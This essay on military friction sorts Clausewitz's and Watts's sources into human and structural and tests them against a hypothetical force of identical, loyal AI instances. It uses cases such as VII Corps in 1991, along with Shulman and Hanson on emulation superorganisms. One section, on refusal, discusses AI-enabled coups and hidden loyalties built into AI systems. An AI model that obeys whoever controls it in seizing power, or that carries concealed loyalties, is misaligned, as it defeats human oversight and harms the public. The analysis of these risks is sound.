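# Human and structural sources of military friction, and what a force of identical AI instances would escape

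## What friction is and how its sources can be sorted

Friction, in military theory, is everything that makes performance in real war fall short of the plan. The Prussian soldier Carl von Clausewitz borrowed the word from mechanics in *On War*, his unfinished book, published after his death in 1831. He used it to explain why campaigns that look easy on a map go wrong for many small reasons that a map can't show. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. Friction was the only concept he knew of that roughly covered the difference between real war and war on paper.

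Some of those reasons lie in people, who get frightened and tired and have careers and opinions to protect. Others lie in distance, time, weather, scattered information, the size of an army, and the enemy. There was little need to separate the two kinds while only people could fight. The distinction starts to matter once we can imagine a force of many running copies of a single AI model, because it would escape some causes of friction and still face the rest.

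### Friction in *On War*

Clausewitz's earliest known use of the word "friction" described obstruction by colleagues, and he later extended it to other sources. The American defence analyst Barry Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, traced that first use to a letter Clausewitz wrote to his future wife in September 1806, less than three weeks before Napoleon's army crushed Prussia at Jena and Auerstädt. The Prussian army then had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and Clausewitz lamented that a gifted man, his teacher Gerhard von Scharnhorst, should suffer constant friction with the opinions of others. By 1811, in a lecture at the Berlin war college, he had added chance events as a separate source. In an 1812 essay for the Prussian crown prince, he added rumours, supply and uncertainty about one's own strength.

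At the end of the first book of *On War*, Clausewitz names danger, bodily exertion, information and friction as the four elements that together make war a medium that resists every activity. He then calls all four together "general friction", so the word has two meanings. "Friction" alone is best used for all four, and "friction in the narrow sense" for the resistance to action that arises inside one's own force from the many people and machines in it.

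Clausewitz illustrates the effect of danger by leading a novice towards the fighting, one level of command at a time. On the hill where the general stands with his staff, shells fall often enough to leave even the bravest a little confused. Further forward, a brigadier of proven courage takes cover behind a house or a tree. Among the infantry, shot passes within an inch of the novice's head and he sees maimed men in front of him. Danger counts as friction because it impairs thinking, and only a very unusual man could meet all this for the first time and still make instant decisions. Habit dulls the impression in about half an hour, but an ordinary person never fully regains his composure.

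On Watts's reading, exertion works in much the same way, because the physical demands of a campaign soon impede clear thought and effective action. Information works differently. A commander has to act on reports that are incomplete and often wrong, and these can lead him to the wrong decision or weaken his resolve to decide at all.

Clausewitz's chapter on friction opens with a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of his day's journey, four or five leagues along a high road, with post-horses (hired horses changed at each station). At the last station but one he finds no horses, or very bad ones. Then come hills, bad roads and a dark night, and he is glad in the end to reach a miserable lodging. A shortage at one point in a supply system, the terrain and the darkness caused all his trouble, without any enemy fire or fear on his part. A machine on the same road would have had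 to deal with all three.

In *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*, Olivia Garard (2023) argues that the example is about travel because the simple acts that war makes difficult are less those of fighting than those of living: marching, sleeping, eating, keeping supplied. Garard, a former US Marine officer, retells the story with an airline flight. The incoming aircraft is late, the gate changes, maintenance takes time, and the airline finally cancels because the delays have used up the hours that the pilots may work at a stretch. Her version adds a human limit, which would not have mattered if the aircraft had come in on time. With pilots who never tired, the flight would have left late instead of being cancelled.

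When Clausewitz turns from the traveller to the army, he puts the emphasis on people. An army looks like a simple machine, he writes, but every part of it is made up of individuals, each with his own friction. In theory, discipline makes a battalion move as one, but in practice its least important man can cause delay and even disorder. Danger and exertion make this so much worse that, he writes, they may be regarded as "the greatest causes of it".

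That sentence supports the view that friction is mainly human, but only for friction in the narrow sense, because "it" refers to the trouble that individual men cause inside a battalion. Clausewitz then turns to incidents that he attributes chiefly to chance. Fog prevents the enemy from being discovered in time, or keeps a report from reaching the general. Rain turns a three-hour march into one of perhaps eight hours and leaves the cavalry stuck in heavy ground. None of this depends on anyone's nerve, although the longer march tires the men more, which will matter for the arithmetic below.

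Watts, following the historian Peter Paret, thinks the paragraph about the traveller is also about friction in the narrow sense. That seems a poor fit, because the traveller commands nobody and his troubles come mostly from the road and the night. If the story illustrates the general concept instead, it supports the view that friction lies largely outside the people who suffer it. The chapter also supports the opposite view, through its example of the battalion.

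Clausewitz's remedy for friction does not settle where it comes from either. The only remedy he knew was to accustom an army to war. Habit strengthens the body in great exertion, the mind in great danger, and the judgment against first impressions. He thought peacetime exercises were a weak substitute, but he valued those that include some of the causes of friction, partly because a young soldier who meets unusual fatigue for the first time tends to blame it on his superiors' blunders and lose heart. All of this acts on people and does not change the roads or the weather. That could mean that most friction comes from people, or that much of it has no remedy. He compared the experienced soldier to an eye that widens in a dark room until it can make out the objects there, which suggests something in between, that practice helps people cope with conditions it does not change.

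Elsewhere in the book Clausewitz comes close to a sorting of his own when he lists three peculiarities of war that defeat any fixed theory of how to conduct it. The first is the moral forces, meaning psychological ones such as hostility, fear, courage and ambition. The second is the living reaction of the enemy, which upsets any regular plan. The third is the uncertainty of all data, which makes commanders plan in a kind of twilight. Of these, only the moral forces depend on the fighters being people. He adds that danger weighs on a commander even when nobody is shooting at him, because he is responsible for everyone entrusted to him. He also says that private interests grow with rank, since soldiers hurried from one danger to the next lose sight of the rest of life, while a man higher up has to look around him and finds interests on every side. A general in a safe headquarters is therefore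 still subject to human friction, and may have more of some kinds than his infantry.

### From eight sources to three

*On War* has no complete list of the sources of friction, and Watts set out to supply one. He keeps danger, physical exertion and imperfect information. He also separates chance, such as a fog bank, from friction in the narrow sense, which is resistance from within. He adds three more sources from elsewhere in the book to these five.

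One source of friction is the physical and political limits on the use of force. An army cannot strike everywhere at once, and governments restrain it for policy reasons. Watts gives the example of nuclear weapons in the Cold War, which both sides left unused because their leaders saw that an all-out exchange could serve no useful end. Another source is the unpredictability of interacting with an enemy who has a will of his own. The eighth is a disconnect between ends and means. Watts argues that in Vietnam, neither search-and-destroy operations nor the gradual bombing of the North suited the aim of building a southern state that could defend itself.

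A concept as broad as this invites the complaint that it covers too much of war to be a precise tool. Watts acknowledges the complaint, and later in the same book he rebuilds the list around three elementary sources:

- The physical and cognitive limits of human beings, which the stress of combat magnifies.
- The dispersal of information over space and time. Knowledge exists only in pieces, in the outside world, in both sides' organisations and in the heads of the participants, and no one holds all of it when a decision is due.
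- Nonlinearity, the property of some processes that a tiny difference at the start can grow into a large difference in the result. Even a very simple computer model of a battle can behave this way.

Chance has no entry in the shorter list because Watts spreads it over all three. Danger and fatigue both fall under human limits.

He calls all three sources structural, meaning they are features of war itself that better engineering cannot remove. Human limits are structural in that sense as long as humans fight. For an AI force, a narrower definition is more helpful, under which a structural source is one that would remain whoever or whatever did the fighting, because it comes from distance, time, information, scale, chance or the enemy. This definition mostly excludes human limits but still includes dispersed information and nonlinearity.

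### A test for sorting the sources

This report sorts sources of friction mainly by asking whether each would remain if every member of the force were a tireless, fearless, loyal copy of the same member. A source that would vanish is human-specific, one that would remain in full is structural, and one that would remain in part is mixed. Limited attention is mixed because attention is narrow in people but finite in any mind. Watts does not apply this test to his list, so the labels below are not his.

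The hypothetical force considered here is made up of AI instances, which are running copies of a single AI model. They all have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to its inputs. Each instance has its own inputs and working memory, so one flying a reconnaissance drone beyond a ridge knows things that one routing fuel trucks does not. The instances act through physical machines that must move, burn fuel and be repaired. They face an enemy, human or machine, that is trying to beat them. They feel no fear or fatigue and have no private interests.

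The absence of private interests is an assumption of the thought experiment. Identical weights alone do not make a copy loyal to its commander, but assuming loyalty lets us see what friction would remain in a favourable case.

| Source in Watts's list | Mark | What the copies escape | What they still face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Human-specific | Fear, confusion, the strain of responsibility | Nothing under this heading; destruction counts as enemy action |
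| Physical exertion | Mixed | Fatigue and its effect on judgment | Fuel, wear and repair |
| Imperfect information | Mixed | Reports that fear or ambition has bent | Reports that are late, lost, partial or planted by the enemy |
| Friction in the narrow sense | Mixed | Rivalry, reluctance, self-interest | Breakdowns, and the work of fitting many parts together |
| Chance | Structural | Nothing | Fog, rain, accidents |
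| Physical and political limits | Structural | Nothing | Distance, time, restraints that a government sets |
| Interaction with the enemy | Structural | Nothing | An opponent who adapts |
| Disconnect between ends and means | Structural | Little | A war aim that force cannot deliver |

Several of these classifications are debatable. Danger is classed as human because Clausewitz counts it as friction for its effect on the mind, and a copy that feels no fear would not suffer that effect. One could still call danger mixed, since a shell can destroy a drone as well as kill a soldier, and either loss disrupts the plan.

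Exertion wears down machines as well as people, though the same reasoning might make it look purely human. Garard writes of the exhaustion "of humans (and now machines)", both of which can take only so much use before they need rest and refit. The traveller's very bad horses were arguably an early example of non-human exhaustion.

Human behaviour accounts for some of the friction that comes from poor information, but probably the smaller part. The essay of 1812 listed troops' tendency to exaggerate their own difficulties among the sources of friction. Honest AI copies would not do that, but they would still be in different places and so have different information. Watts asks anyone who has held a senior post in a company or an armed service to consider how much they did not know about their own organisation, and only some of that ignorance can have come from people hiding things.

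Friction in the narrow sense is the hardest entry to classify because it covers troubles that have little in common. The quarrels at headquarters in 1806 would vanish, but a convoy would still have to wait while another unit used the only bridge, however devoted both units were to the same cause. We would need evidence to know how much friction comes from each kind of trouble, because the test cannot settle that.

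The two political entries are structural for a slightly odd reason. People cause them, but the people are outside the force. Loyal copies would respect a government's restraints, and they would also pursue an unsuitable aim as diligently as a suitable one. (A commander who picks his means to suit his career would be a human-specific contribution, which is why the table has "little" and not "nothing" in the last row.)

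That leaves one human-specific source, three mixed ones and four structural ones. These counts don't measure how much friction each kind causes. The top two rows of the table are the sources Clausewitz called the greatest causes of trouble in a battalion, and they might cause more friction than the other six together. The counts also depend on how finely the sources are divided. On the three-source list, human limits are mixed, since even a tireless mind can absorb only so much in a given time, and the other two sources are structural.

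Watts writes that all eight sources of friction, even chance, come down to things that affect how clearly people can think and how well they can act. If that were right as it stands, this whole exercise would be pointless. The claim is plausible as an account of how people experience friction, since a plan fails through somebody's decision or inability to carry one out, but it is less plausible as an account of where friction comes from. A report that never arrives harms whoever needed it, human or not. Most of the eight sources still apply if one replaces "people" with "whoever has to decide", and Watts's own later emphasis on dispersed information and nonlinearity also suggests that friction does not depend only on human limits.

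The test also identifies only the friction that a force of copies would avoid. It does not cover any friction that copies would introduce, such as shared error, in which many instances make the same mistake at once because they are copies of one model.

### Why the shares of friction need not add up to 100%

Even if every source of friction could be clearly labeled as human or structural, it would still be hard to say how much friction is human, because causes can multiply each other's effects.

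If a task should take 1 hour, but human causes double the time and structural causes triple it, the task takes 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 hours, and the friction is the 5 excess hours. Removing only the human causes cuts the time to 3 hours, which saves 3 of the 5 excess hours, or 60%. Removing only the structural causes cuts it to 2 hours, which saves 4 of the 5, or 80%, so the two shares add up to 140%.

Acting alone, the human causes would add 1 hour and the structural causes 2, which accounts for 3 of the 5 excess hours. The other 2 arise only when both kinds of cause are present, because the human causes double the hours added by the structural causes as well as the original hour. Removing either kind would eliminate those 2 hours, so they count toward the effect of each.

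The order of removal therefore matters. Removing the human causes first eliminates 60% of the original excess, but removing them after the structural causes saves just 1 hour, or 20%. The structural share is likewise 80% if those causes are removed first and 40% if they are removed second. Splitting the joint hours evenly gives 40% for human causes and 60% for structural ones, but the even split is only an accounting convention.

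None of this happens if the causes simply add. With 1 extra hour from human causes and 2 from structural ones, the task takes 4 hours, and the shares are one third and two thirds no matter which is removed first. Some friction surely works like this; a quarrel that wastes ten minutes may do so in any weather. But the examples above suggest that much of it multiplies, or at least interacts. Rain lengthens the march, and the longer march exhausts the men. In Garard's airport, the late aircraft makes the pilots' working hours run out. These are illustrations, not measurements, and real causes will not have multipliers as neat as 2 and 3.

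Suppose a task would take one hour without friction, and human causes multiply that time by *h* and structural causes by *s*. Removing the human causes saves *s*(*h* − 1) of the *hs* − 1 hours that friction adds. If *h* stays at 2 while worsening conditions raise *s* from 3 to 10, the saving grows from 3 hours to 10, but its share of the friction falls from 60% to about 53% (10 of 19 hours) and approaches one half as *s* keeps growing. A force without human weaknesses would thus save the most hours where structural conditions are worst, but would remove a smaller fraction of its friction there.

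The order of removal, at least, is settled for the imagined force, because it loses the human causes and keeps the structural ones. The relevant figure in the original example is therefore 60%, and the task that should have taken 1 hour takes 3.

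## The case that friction is mainly human

Friction is mainly human only if the human multiplier in that arithmetic is large, and there are good reasons to believe it is. Bodies wear out faster than plans allow for, and the members of an army have goals that differ from the army's. Watts makes the most developed argument from the body, though he counts human limits as only one of three sources of friction.

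### The four-day limit

Watts argues that people in ground combat can operate continuously for about four days before they risk a steep fall in effectiveness, and that this limit has not changed in at least 130 years. His older evidence comes from Robert E. Lee's Confederate Army of Northern Virginia (1862–65). The historian Douglas Southall Freeman wrote that its men could stand almost anything for four days, but that on the fifth "in almost every instance they would crack." The newer evidence comes from the US VII Corps in the 1991 Gulf War. Richard Swain, the historian of the army that included VII Corps, recalled Freeman's warning when he tried to explain the corps's last night of fighting.

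Weapons, vehicles and radios changed almost completely between Lee's campaigns and 1991. If the limit stayed the same, it probably comes from something that did not change, and the obvious candidate is the human body. Watts traces the limit to the conditions in which the genus *Homo* emerged two to three million years ago.

Two armies are not many, though, and for each of them the evidence is a historian's judgment, with no measurement behind it. Watts also concedes that the limit varies between people and groups, and that forces have kept going for longer than four days when their members slept whenever they could. That makes it look more like a limit on lost sleep than on days of fighting. An army with enough people to work in shifts could get past it, at the price of needing more people. (Controlled studies of sleep loss are a better guide to the size of the effect than either campaign.)

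### VII Corps in February 1991

The US-led coalition began its ground attack on Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait at about 4 a.m. on 24 February. Marines pushed towards Kuwait City from the south. VII Corps, under Lieutenant General Frederick Franks, was part of a wide swing through the desert to the west to destroy the Republican Guard, the coalition's main target. The heavy units were supposed to wait a day. But General Norman Schwarzkopf, the theatre commander, heard that the Iraqis were carrying out demolitions in Kuwait City, which suggested that they were about to leave, so he moved the heavy attack up to 3 p.m. As darkness approached, Franks consulted his three division commanders and stopped until daybreak, which Schwarzkopf had not wanted. Swain, whom Watts quotes, wrote that the battle Franks was fighting had begun to diverge from the one Schwarzkopf envisioned from his basement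 headquarters in Riyadh.

By the night of 27 February, key people in the chain of command had slept little since the attack began, and many were close to physical and mental exhaustion. Units were no longer where higher headquarters thought they were, and messages were becoming less clear in both directions. According to *The Great Escape* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Schwarzkopf announced that evening that "the gate is closed" on the Republican Guard partly because he was confused about where his own forces were. The gate was still open, but the announcement added to the pressure for a ceasefire.

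Shortly after 11 p.m. Franks's superior at Third Army, Lieutenant General John Yeosock, warned him that a ceasefire might begin at 5 a.m. By 1:30 a.m. VII Corps had stopped and turned to protecting itself. At about 3 a.m. Schwarzkopf moved the ceasefire to 8 a.m. He now wanted as much Iraqi equipment as possible destroyed before then, and a road junction near Safwan, just inside Iraq, captured.

VII Corps had a written order to seize the junction. Officers at the corps seem to have understood that they should attack it, or stop the enemy from using it, and they considered sending helicopters. The nearest infantry division kept driving east towards its old objective. Its commander was travelling with two tanks near the front and could reach the corps only through a relay. At 7:23 a.m. a false report that Americans had fired on Americans halted the advance. Schwarzkopf's headquarters meanwhile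 heard that the junction was secure, although no ground troops had occupied it.

Parts of the Republican Guard escaped with their tanks. When they threatened Kuwait again in October 1994, the United States had to send forces back.

Swain attributed the loss of tight control to fatigue, and Watts follows him. Fatigue surely caused some of it. Major General Rupert Smith, who commanded the British division in the corps, began to issue his orders in writing so that tired senders and listeners would not confuse each other, which suggests that he saw fatigue as a real source of error. The misreading of "seize" in the small hours also looks like a tired person's mistake, though alert people misread orders too.

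The early halt is a weaker example. The corps had heard that the fighting might end at 5 a.m., and an order to stop had to pass through nine levels of command to reach the platoons, so it made sense to issue it early. Rested officers who received that message might well have done the same. Tireless copies would have passed the order down faster and could perhaps have stopped later, but they would still have had to restart an attack after their superiors changed their minds.

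The gap between reported and real positions also mostly fails the sorting test. It began on the first evening, before anyone had lost several nights' sleep to the offensive. The Iraqi armoured units then left the positions they had held before the attack, and the Americans lost track of them in some of the worst weather of the campaign. The ground war lasted 100 hours, too short for anyone to learn how far to trust the reports coming up the chain. A force of identical AI instances would have faced the same rain and moving enemy.

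The timing doesn't fit a four-day limit neatly either. The halt came on the fifth calendar day, but only about 82 hours after the corps began its own attack and less than 94 hours after the first coalition units moved. The war ended that morning, so nobody found out how the corps would have performed on a full fifth day.

Other explanations for the Guard's escape do not involve fatigue. A June article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1993) blamed the tanks' frequent need for fuel and too much emphasis on keeping the armoured units in step. A rebuttal published by the Institute in August called the fuel shortage a "flawed premise" and said that critics had misread Schwarzkopf's orders to Franks. The role of fuel is still disputed, but the emphasis on keeping in step is harder to dismiss, because Watts himself counts it among the reasons the Guard got away. That emphasis came from army doctrine,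 which well-rested officers would also have followed.

VII Corps is therefore good evidence that exhaustion makes an army clumsier, and poor evidence that exhaustion was the main thing wrong that night.

### A root "in ourselves"

Watts's larger argument does not depend on the four-day figure. He writes that friction will survive any technology because at least one of its roots lies "not in the weapons we wield but in ourselves."

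On this view, biology limits how much a person in combat can take in, relate to what he already knows, decide, and carry out in a given time. As he nears these limits, his abilities start to fail. Fighter pilots under stress tend first to stop hearing their crew and wingmen, and some who realised they were about to lose a fight have frozen at the controls and flown straight ahead until the enemy shot them down. A capable opponent will try to push people to that point. Training and experience hold off these effects, but Watts sees no reliable way to remove the limits without re-engineering the species. Better sensors do not help, because they give more information to people who are already overloaded, and who will ignore or misread more of it as their stress increases.

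He finds a similar problem in strategic surprise. News of the attack on Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck the Philippines, but the American commanders there did not respond urgently. Watts relies on Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, which traced the possibility of surprise to "the conditions of human perception", including a tendency to notice whatever fits one's expectations. The Philippine case may be the best kind of evidence for the human view, because the commanders had the information and failed to use it.

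But the commanders in Manila had reasons. They correctly believed that Japan's large carriers were all busy at Hawaii, but wrongly believed that Japanese fighters could not reach them from Formosa (now Taiwan). A fearless and tireless copy that started from the same intelligence could have reached the same conclusion. It would have avoided the error only if it had questioned the estimate of the fighters' range, and it would not necessarily have done so just because it wasn't tired.

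Watts also only claims that the limits matter "so long as humans and their purposes remain an integral part of war." He thinks the presence of people is enough to make friction impossible to eliminate. Removing them wouldn't necessarily eliminate it, since his list of sources also includes dispersed information and nonlinearity, but it would remove one of his reasons for thinking that friction will always be hard to reduce by much. His argument therefore allows that friction could be much lower in a force without people, but gives no estimate of how much.

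The condition also includes human purposes, which are harder to remove from a war than human soldiers. A force of copies would presumably fight for a human government. On 27 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush decided when to stop the Gulf War, with advice from people who had an inaccurate picture of the front, and he could have made the same decision about an army of machines.

### Private interest

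Private interest is a different kind of human source of friction, because rest does not cure it. Soldiers shirk, officers embellish their reports, and services compete for money and credit. Some men desert, and whole units sometimes refuse to attack. Agency loss is the performance an organization loses because its members pursue aims other than its own. Armies also devote resources to limiting it, including inspectors, military police, courts and second reports to check the first. A force without private interests could do without much of that.

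In October 1944, Japanese aircraft attacked an American carrier fleet off Formosa for several days. Many of the crews were inexperienced and attacked in poor light, and they reported one burning ship after another. Based on these reports, Tokyo announced that the crews had sunk eleven carriers. They had actually crippled two cruisers and sunk no carriers.

The errors up to that point could all have been honest mistakes, since a crew that sees a fire on the water at dusk can take a crashed aircraft for a burning ship. But reconnaissance soon found American carriers still at sea, which gave the naval staff reason to doubt the victory, and they did not tell the army. The army had planned to fight its decisive battle for the Philippines on Luzon. Believing that the American fleet was badly weakened, it chose to fight on Leyte instead and sent reinforcements there by sea. On 11 November aircraft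 from the American carriers destroyed a troop convoy in Ormoc Bay, on Leyte's west coast.

Loyal copies could have made the first mistake, which came from darkness, distance and smoke, but they would have had no reason to hide the correction. The army decided on Leyte after the navy had grounds for doubt, so the human-specific part of the friction probably caused most of the damage in this case. Removing private interest would have prevented the silence in Tokyo, but it would not have prevented the false report about the Safwan junction. Nobody gained from that report, which most likely arose because staff officers confused a helicopter attack with an occupation by troops.

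### Copies that share a goal

Some writers on digital minds have argued that copies would largely escape this kind of loss, though they were not writing about Clausewitz and mostly discussed emulations, software models of particular human brains detailed enough to do the work of the originals. Carl Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

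Shulman's proposal deals with both fatigue and disloyalty by copying an emulation from a chosen saved state. The owner saves the emulation when it is rested and working at its best, starts a fresh copy for each short task, and deletes the copy when the task is done. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. To ensure loyalty, the owner tests copies of the saved state exhaustively, in staged situations and by inspecting the software directly, until its motives are clear. Every later copy then starts with those motives. Billions of them, he wrote, could staff "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force."

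He also considered a war between a superorganism and a society of self-concerned individuals, in which either side could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own members to retaliation. Each individual in the society would face a 90% chance of death, while the superorganism could treat the loss as routine deletion and rebuild. This advantage goes well beyond reduced friction, because a force that does not mind its own losses can make threats that a human army cannot.

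Nick Bostrom made a shorter version of the point in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he listed goal coordination among the advantages of digital minds. Large groups of people hardly ever achieve complete unity of purpose, and he expected a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal to avoid the problem. He assumed the common goal, so his argument does not show that copying alone would produce one.

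Copying a soldier might not produce a force with common aims. If he cares most about his own survival, each of his copies will care most about its own, and each will want another copy to cross the bridge first, so they will conflict even though their values are identical. Shulman was aware of this and relied on choosing the right people to copy. The most suitable would be those who regard deletion as no worse than losing the memory of one evening, or who would die for a cause many times over if other copies carried it on.

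The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about emulations since the 1990s, replied on his blog Overcoming Bias, in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepted that shared values help, but doubted they help very much: "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." He also doubted that the values would stay matched, because parts of a large system that adapt separately to local circumstances might also change their values separately, and detecting and correcting the differences could take a lot of effort. Evolution and culture have long made people loyal to their teams, and he suspected that pushing minds further in that direction would weaken some other ability, perhaps mental agility.

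Shulman had already proposed deleting each copy before it has time to diverge. Hanson objected that this throws away what the copies learn. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a copy specialised in it, and it may be hard to merge the specialists back into one mind.

The objection would matter a great deal in a war. Suppose a copy has watched one valley for a week and learned which tracks the enemy uses after rain. If its commander replaces it every hour with the original saved state, it stays loyal but loses what it learned each time. Shulman allows for this case by having the owner save a new state after the copy has learned what it needs, and run short-lived copies from there. But then the copies that specialise in the valley, in fuel and in air defence each start from a different saved state, and the owner has to test the loyalty of each. Divergence then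 grows with the number of specialities instead of with time, which is probably easier to manage but still a problem.

AI instances, as this report defines them, start from a somewhat better position because their weights stay the same while they work. They can diverge only through their inputs and working memory. Clearing that memory restores the original, but here too the instance loses what it has learned.

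Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), describes an economy of emulations and again gives copies a limited advantage. Copies of one person form clans whose members trust each other more than they trust outsiders, but they live among firms, laws and rivals. In the earlier reply, he had conceded that workers copied from one highly trained emulation and doing similar jobs would agree more easily, but he saw no reason to expect much more coordination at larger scales. For an army, that would mean close agreement within a squadron of drones and less between the drones and the supply depots.

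The disagreement is partly about what tasks the copies would do. If most of a war consisted of short tasks that need no local knowledge, Shulman's method would remove nearly all agency loss with few drawbacks. Hanson's objection becomes stronger the more the tasks depend on long experience in one place.

### Refusal as a restraint

Refusal reduces an army's performance, but it can also stop wasteful attacks. In the spring of 1917, after an offensive had failed with heavy casualties, soldiers in roughly half of the French army's divisions took part in mutinies. Most of them still held their trenches against the Germans, but they would not make further attacks of the same kind. Their new commander, Philippe Pétain, had some of the leaders shot, but he also improved leave and food and put off large offensives. For the generals who had planned those offensives, the mutinies were friction of the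 worst sort, but they also ended a series of attacks that had killed a great many men for little ground.

Refusal can also protect people outside the army. In Moscow in August 1991, KGB special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon afterwards.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that someone who wants to seize power has always needed many other people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems replace those people and obey whoever controls them, that need disappears. The paper also warns that a developer or an official could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve the state. Shulman had already written in 2010 that a superorganism's copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism."

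The thought experiment assumes that the copies are loyal to their commander, so it counts the end of refusal as an advantage, but whether it is one depends on the order. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, which would deliberately restore some of that friction. The French mutinies spread from unit to unit over several weeks, so Pétain had time to respond. Copies of one model that received the same order would probably reach the same verdict on whether it was lawful, and at about the same time. One misjudgment could therefore stop an army that should have moved, or leave nobody in it to object to an unlawful order.

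## The case that friction is mainly structural

On the structural view, most of the trouble in war would hamper any force, like the rain and the retreating enemy that VII Corps met in 1991. Watts supplies much of the material for this view too, because two of his three elementary sources of friction, dispersed information and nonlinearity, do not obviously depend on fear or fatigue. The rest comes from the history of surprise attacks, the casualty rates of large and small units, and the weather. Some of these arguments depend on human weakness more than they seem to, so each needs to be checked against the imagined force of identical AI instances.

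### Knowledge that no one can collect

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central planner could not match a market. Much of the knowledge an economy runs on concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. A shipper can use that knowledge, but a planning office works with statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that matter locally. Markets avoid this problem by using prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users start to economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

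An army faces the central planner's problem of using information scattered among many people, but it has no market prices to convey that information. Watts based his account of dispersed information on Hayek's later work, which added that people discover much of what they know only while working on a task, so they could not have reported it beforehand. Some facts also depend on choices that nobody has made yet.

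Copies would gain most with knowledge that one of them already has. A lieutenant squeezes a day's observations into a short radio call, but an AI instance could send another its entire working memory, and the recipient would probably understand it much as the sender did. Reading takes time, however, even for a fast reader. If 1,000 instances each record one page a minute and their commander can read 50 pages a minute, it can keep up with 50 of them. For the other 950 it needs summaries, which leave out local details just as Hayek's statistics did. The enemy may also jam the link or destroy the sender. (The theory of teams, which comes up later, gives a way to calculate what a group loses like this.)

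Watts also draws on the idea of tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but cannot fully state. Most of us can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. Aircrew who fly together for a long time gain similar knowledge of how the others will react to unexpected events. Watts cites Israel's dominance over Arab air forces from 1967 to 1982 as an example of how valuable such knowledge can be, and he expects friction in the narrow sense to last as long as military units depend on it.

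The argument from tacit knowledge depends more on the force being human than the rest of the structural case does. Tacit knowledge causes friction because people cannot write it down, so each newcomer has to acquire it again. What a model learned in training is in its weights, so every copy has it, whether or not anyone can put it into words. A copy could also guess how another copy would react by considering what it would do itself, as long as it knew what the other had seen. Often it would not know, and dispersed information would again cause friction. Skills an instance picks up on the spot are harder to share than what it learned in training, for the reasons Hanson gave against Shulman.

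Sharing information does not help when the relevant facts do not exist yet. More than two years after the Gulf War, analysts were still arguing about whether the coalition had destroyed enough of the Republican Guard to stop it from threatening Iraq's neighbours. Watts points out that Western observers could not settle the question until the Guard returned in October 1994. A perfect tank count in February 1991 would have shown what Iraq could still do, but not what it would decide to do more than three years later.

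### A weapons programme that planners did not understand

The Iraqi nuclear programme is probably the best single case for the structural view. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that could have produced plutonium for weapons. As Watts recounts, Iraq concluded that a reactor was too easy a target and switched from plutonium to enriched uranium. It pursued three methods of enrichment at once, dispersed the work, bought equipment through front companies, misled international inspectors and built decoy facilities. Most Western observers wrongly believed that Iraq's efforts lay largely dormant for five or six years after the Israeli strike.

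In 1991 the coalition had laser-guided bombs that could hit a chosen building, but by the last days of the war its planners had identified fewer than half of the sites where Iraq did nuclear work. Once the bombing started, Iraq moved and hid still more of the programme, including nuclear material. The air campaign halted the work and damaged many parts of the programme, but did not achieve its stated aim of eliminating it. The coalition learned how Iraq had organised the programme only after the ceasefire, when inspectors pieced the evidence together.

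Fear and fatigue had little to do with this failure. Loyal, tireless analysts might have done somewhat better, perhaps by going through more photographs and shipping records, or by questioning the assumption that the 1981 raid had set Iraq back so far. But the missing facts were in Iraq, and a capable government was working hard to hide them, as a machine opponent could too.

Human disloyalty even helped reveal some of Iraq's secrets, though only after the war. In December 1990 Iraq had prepared to use biological weapons against the coalition, and outsiders learned of this only in August 1995, after some of Saddam Hussein's closest associates defected. Watts notes that if Iraq had destroyed the evidence and everyone involved had kept silent until death, nobody could have recovered the facts. An enemy force of loyal copies would have no defectors. In a war between two such forces, each might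 therefore have less friction from disloyalty in its own ranks but more uncertainty about the other.

### Surprise without bias

Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor, cited earlier for the human view, also contains much of the case against it. As Watts summarises it, the US government had remarkably good information about Japan by December 1941. Its codebreakers could read Japan's top-priority diplomatic messages, the navy studied patterns in Japanese military radio traffic, and the embassy in Tokyo and several newspaper correspondents reported accurately on Japanese politics. Washington did not know when or exactly where Japan would attack, or how desperate and daring its leaders were.

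Wohlstetter blamed part of the failure on false expectations. The prevailing theory was that Japan would attack Siberia, and commanders in Hawaii worried more about sabotage than about an air raid. Earlier false alarms had also dulled the response to later alerts. Copies would presumably not grow weary of alarms. But the thought experiment does not remove the habit of reading new evidence in the light of old beliefs, because that habit does not come from fatigue, fear or private interest. An AI model also has expectations from its training, and all its copies would start with the same ones.

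Even unbiased analysts would sometimes be surprised. Suppose an attack comes on one day in a thousand, and a certain warning sign appears on 90% of the days with an attack and on 5% of the others. Over 1,000 days, the sign appears about 50 times without an attack and, on average, 0.9 times with one. An unbiased analyst who sees it should put the chance of an attack at just under 2%. If he advises against emptying the harbour on that evidence alone, he is reasoning correctly, but he will still be wrong on the day of the attack. Several independent signs together would help a great deal, which gives the enemy a reason to suppress some and fake others, as Japan did in 1941.

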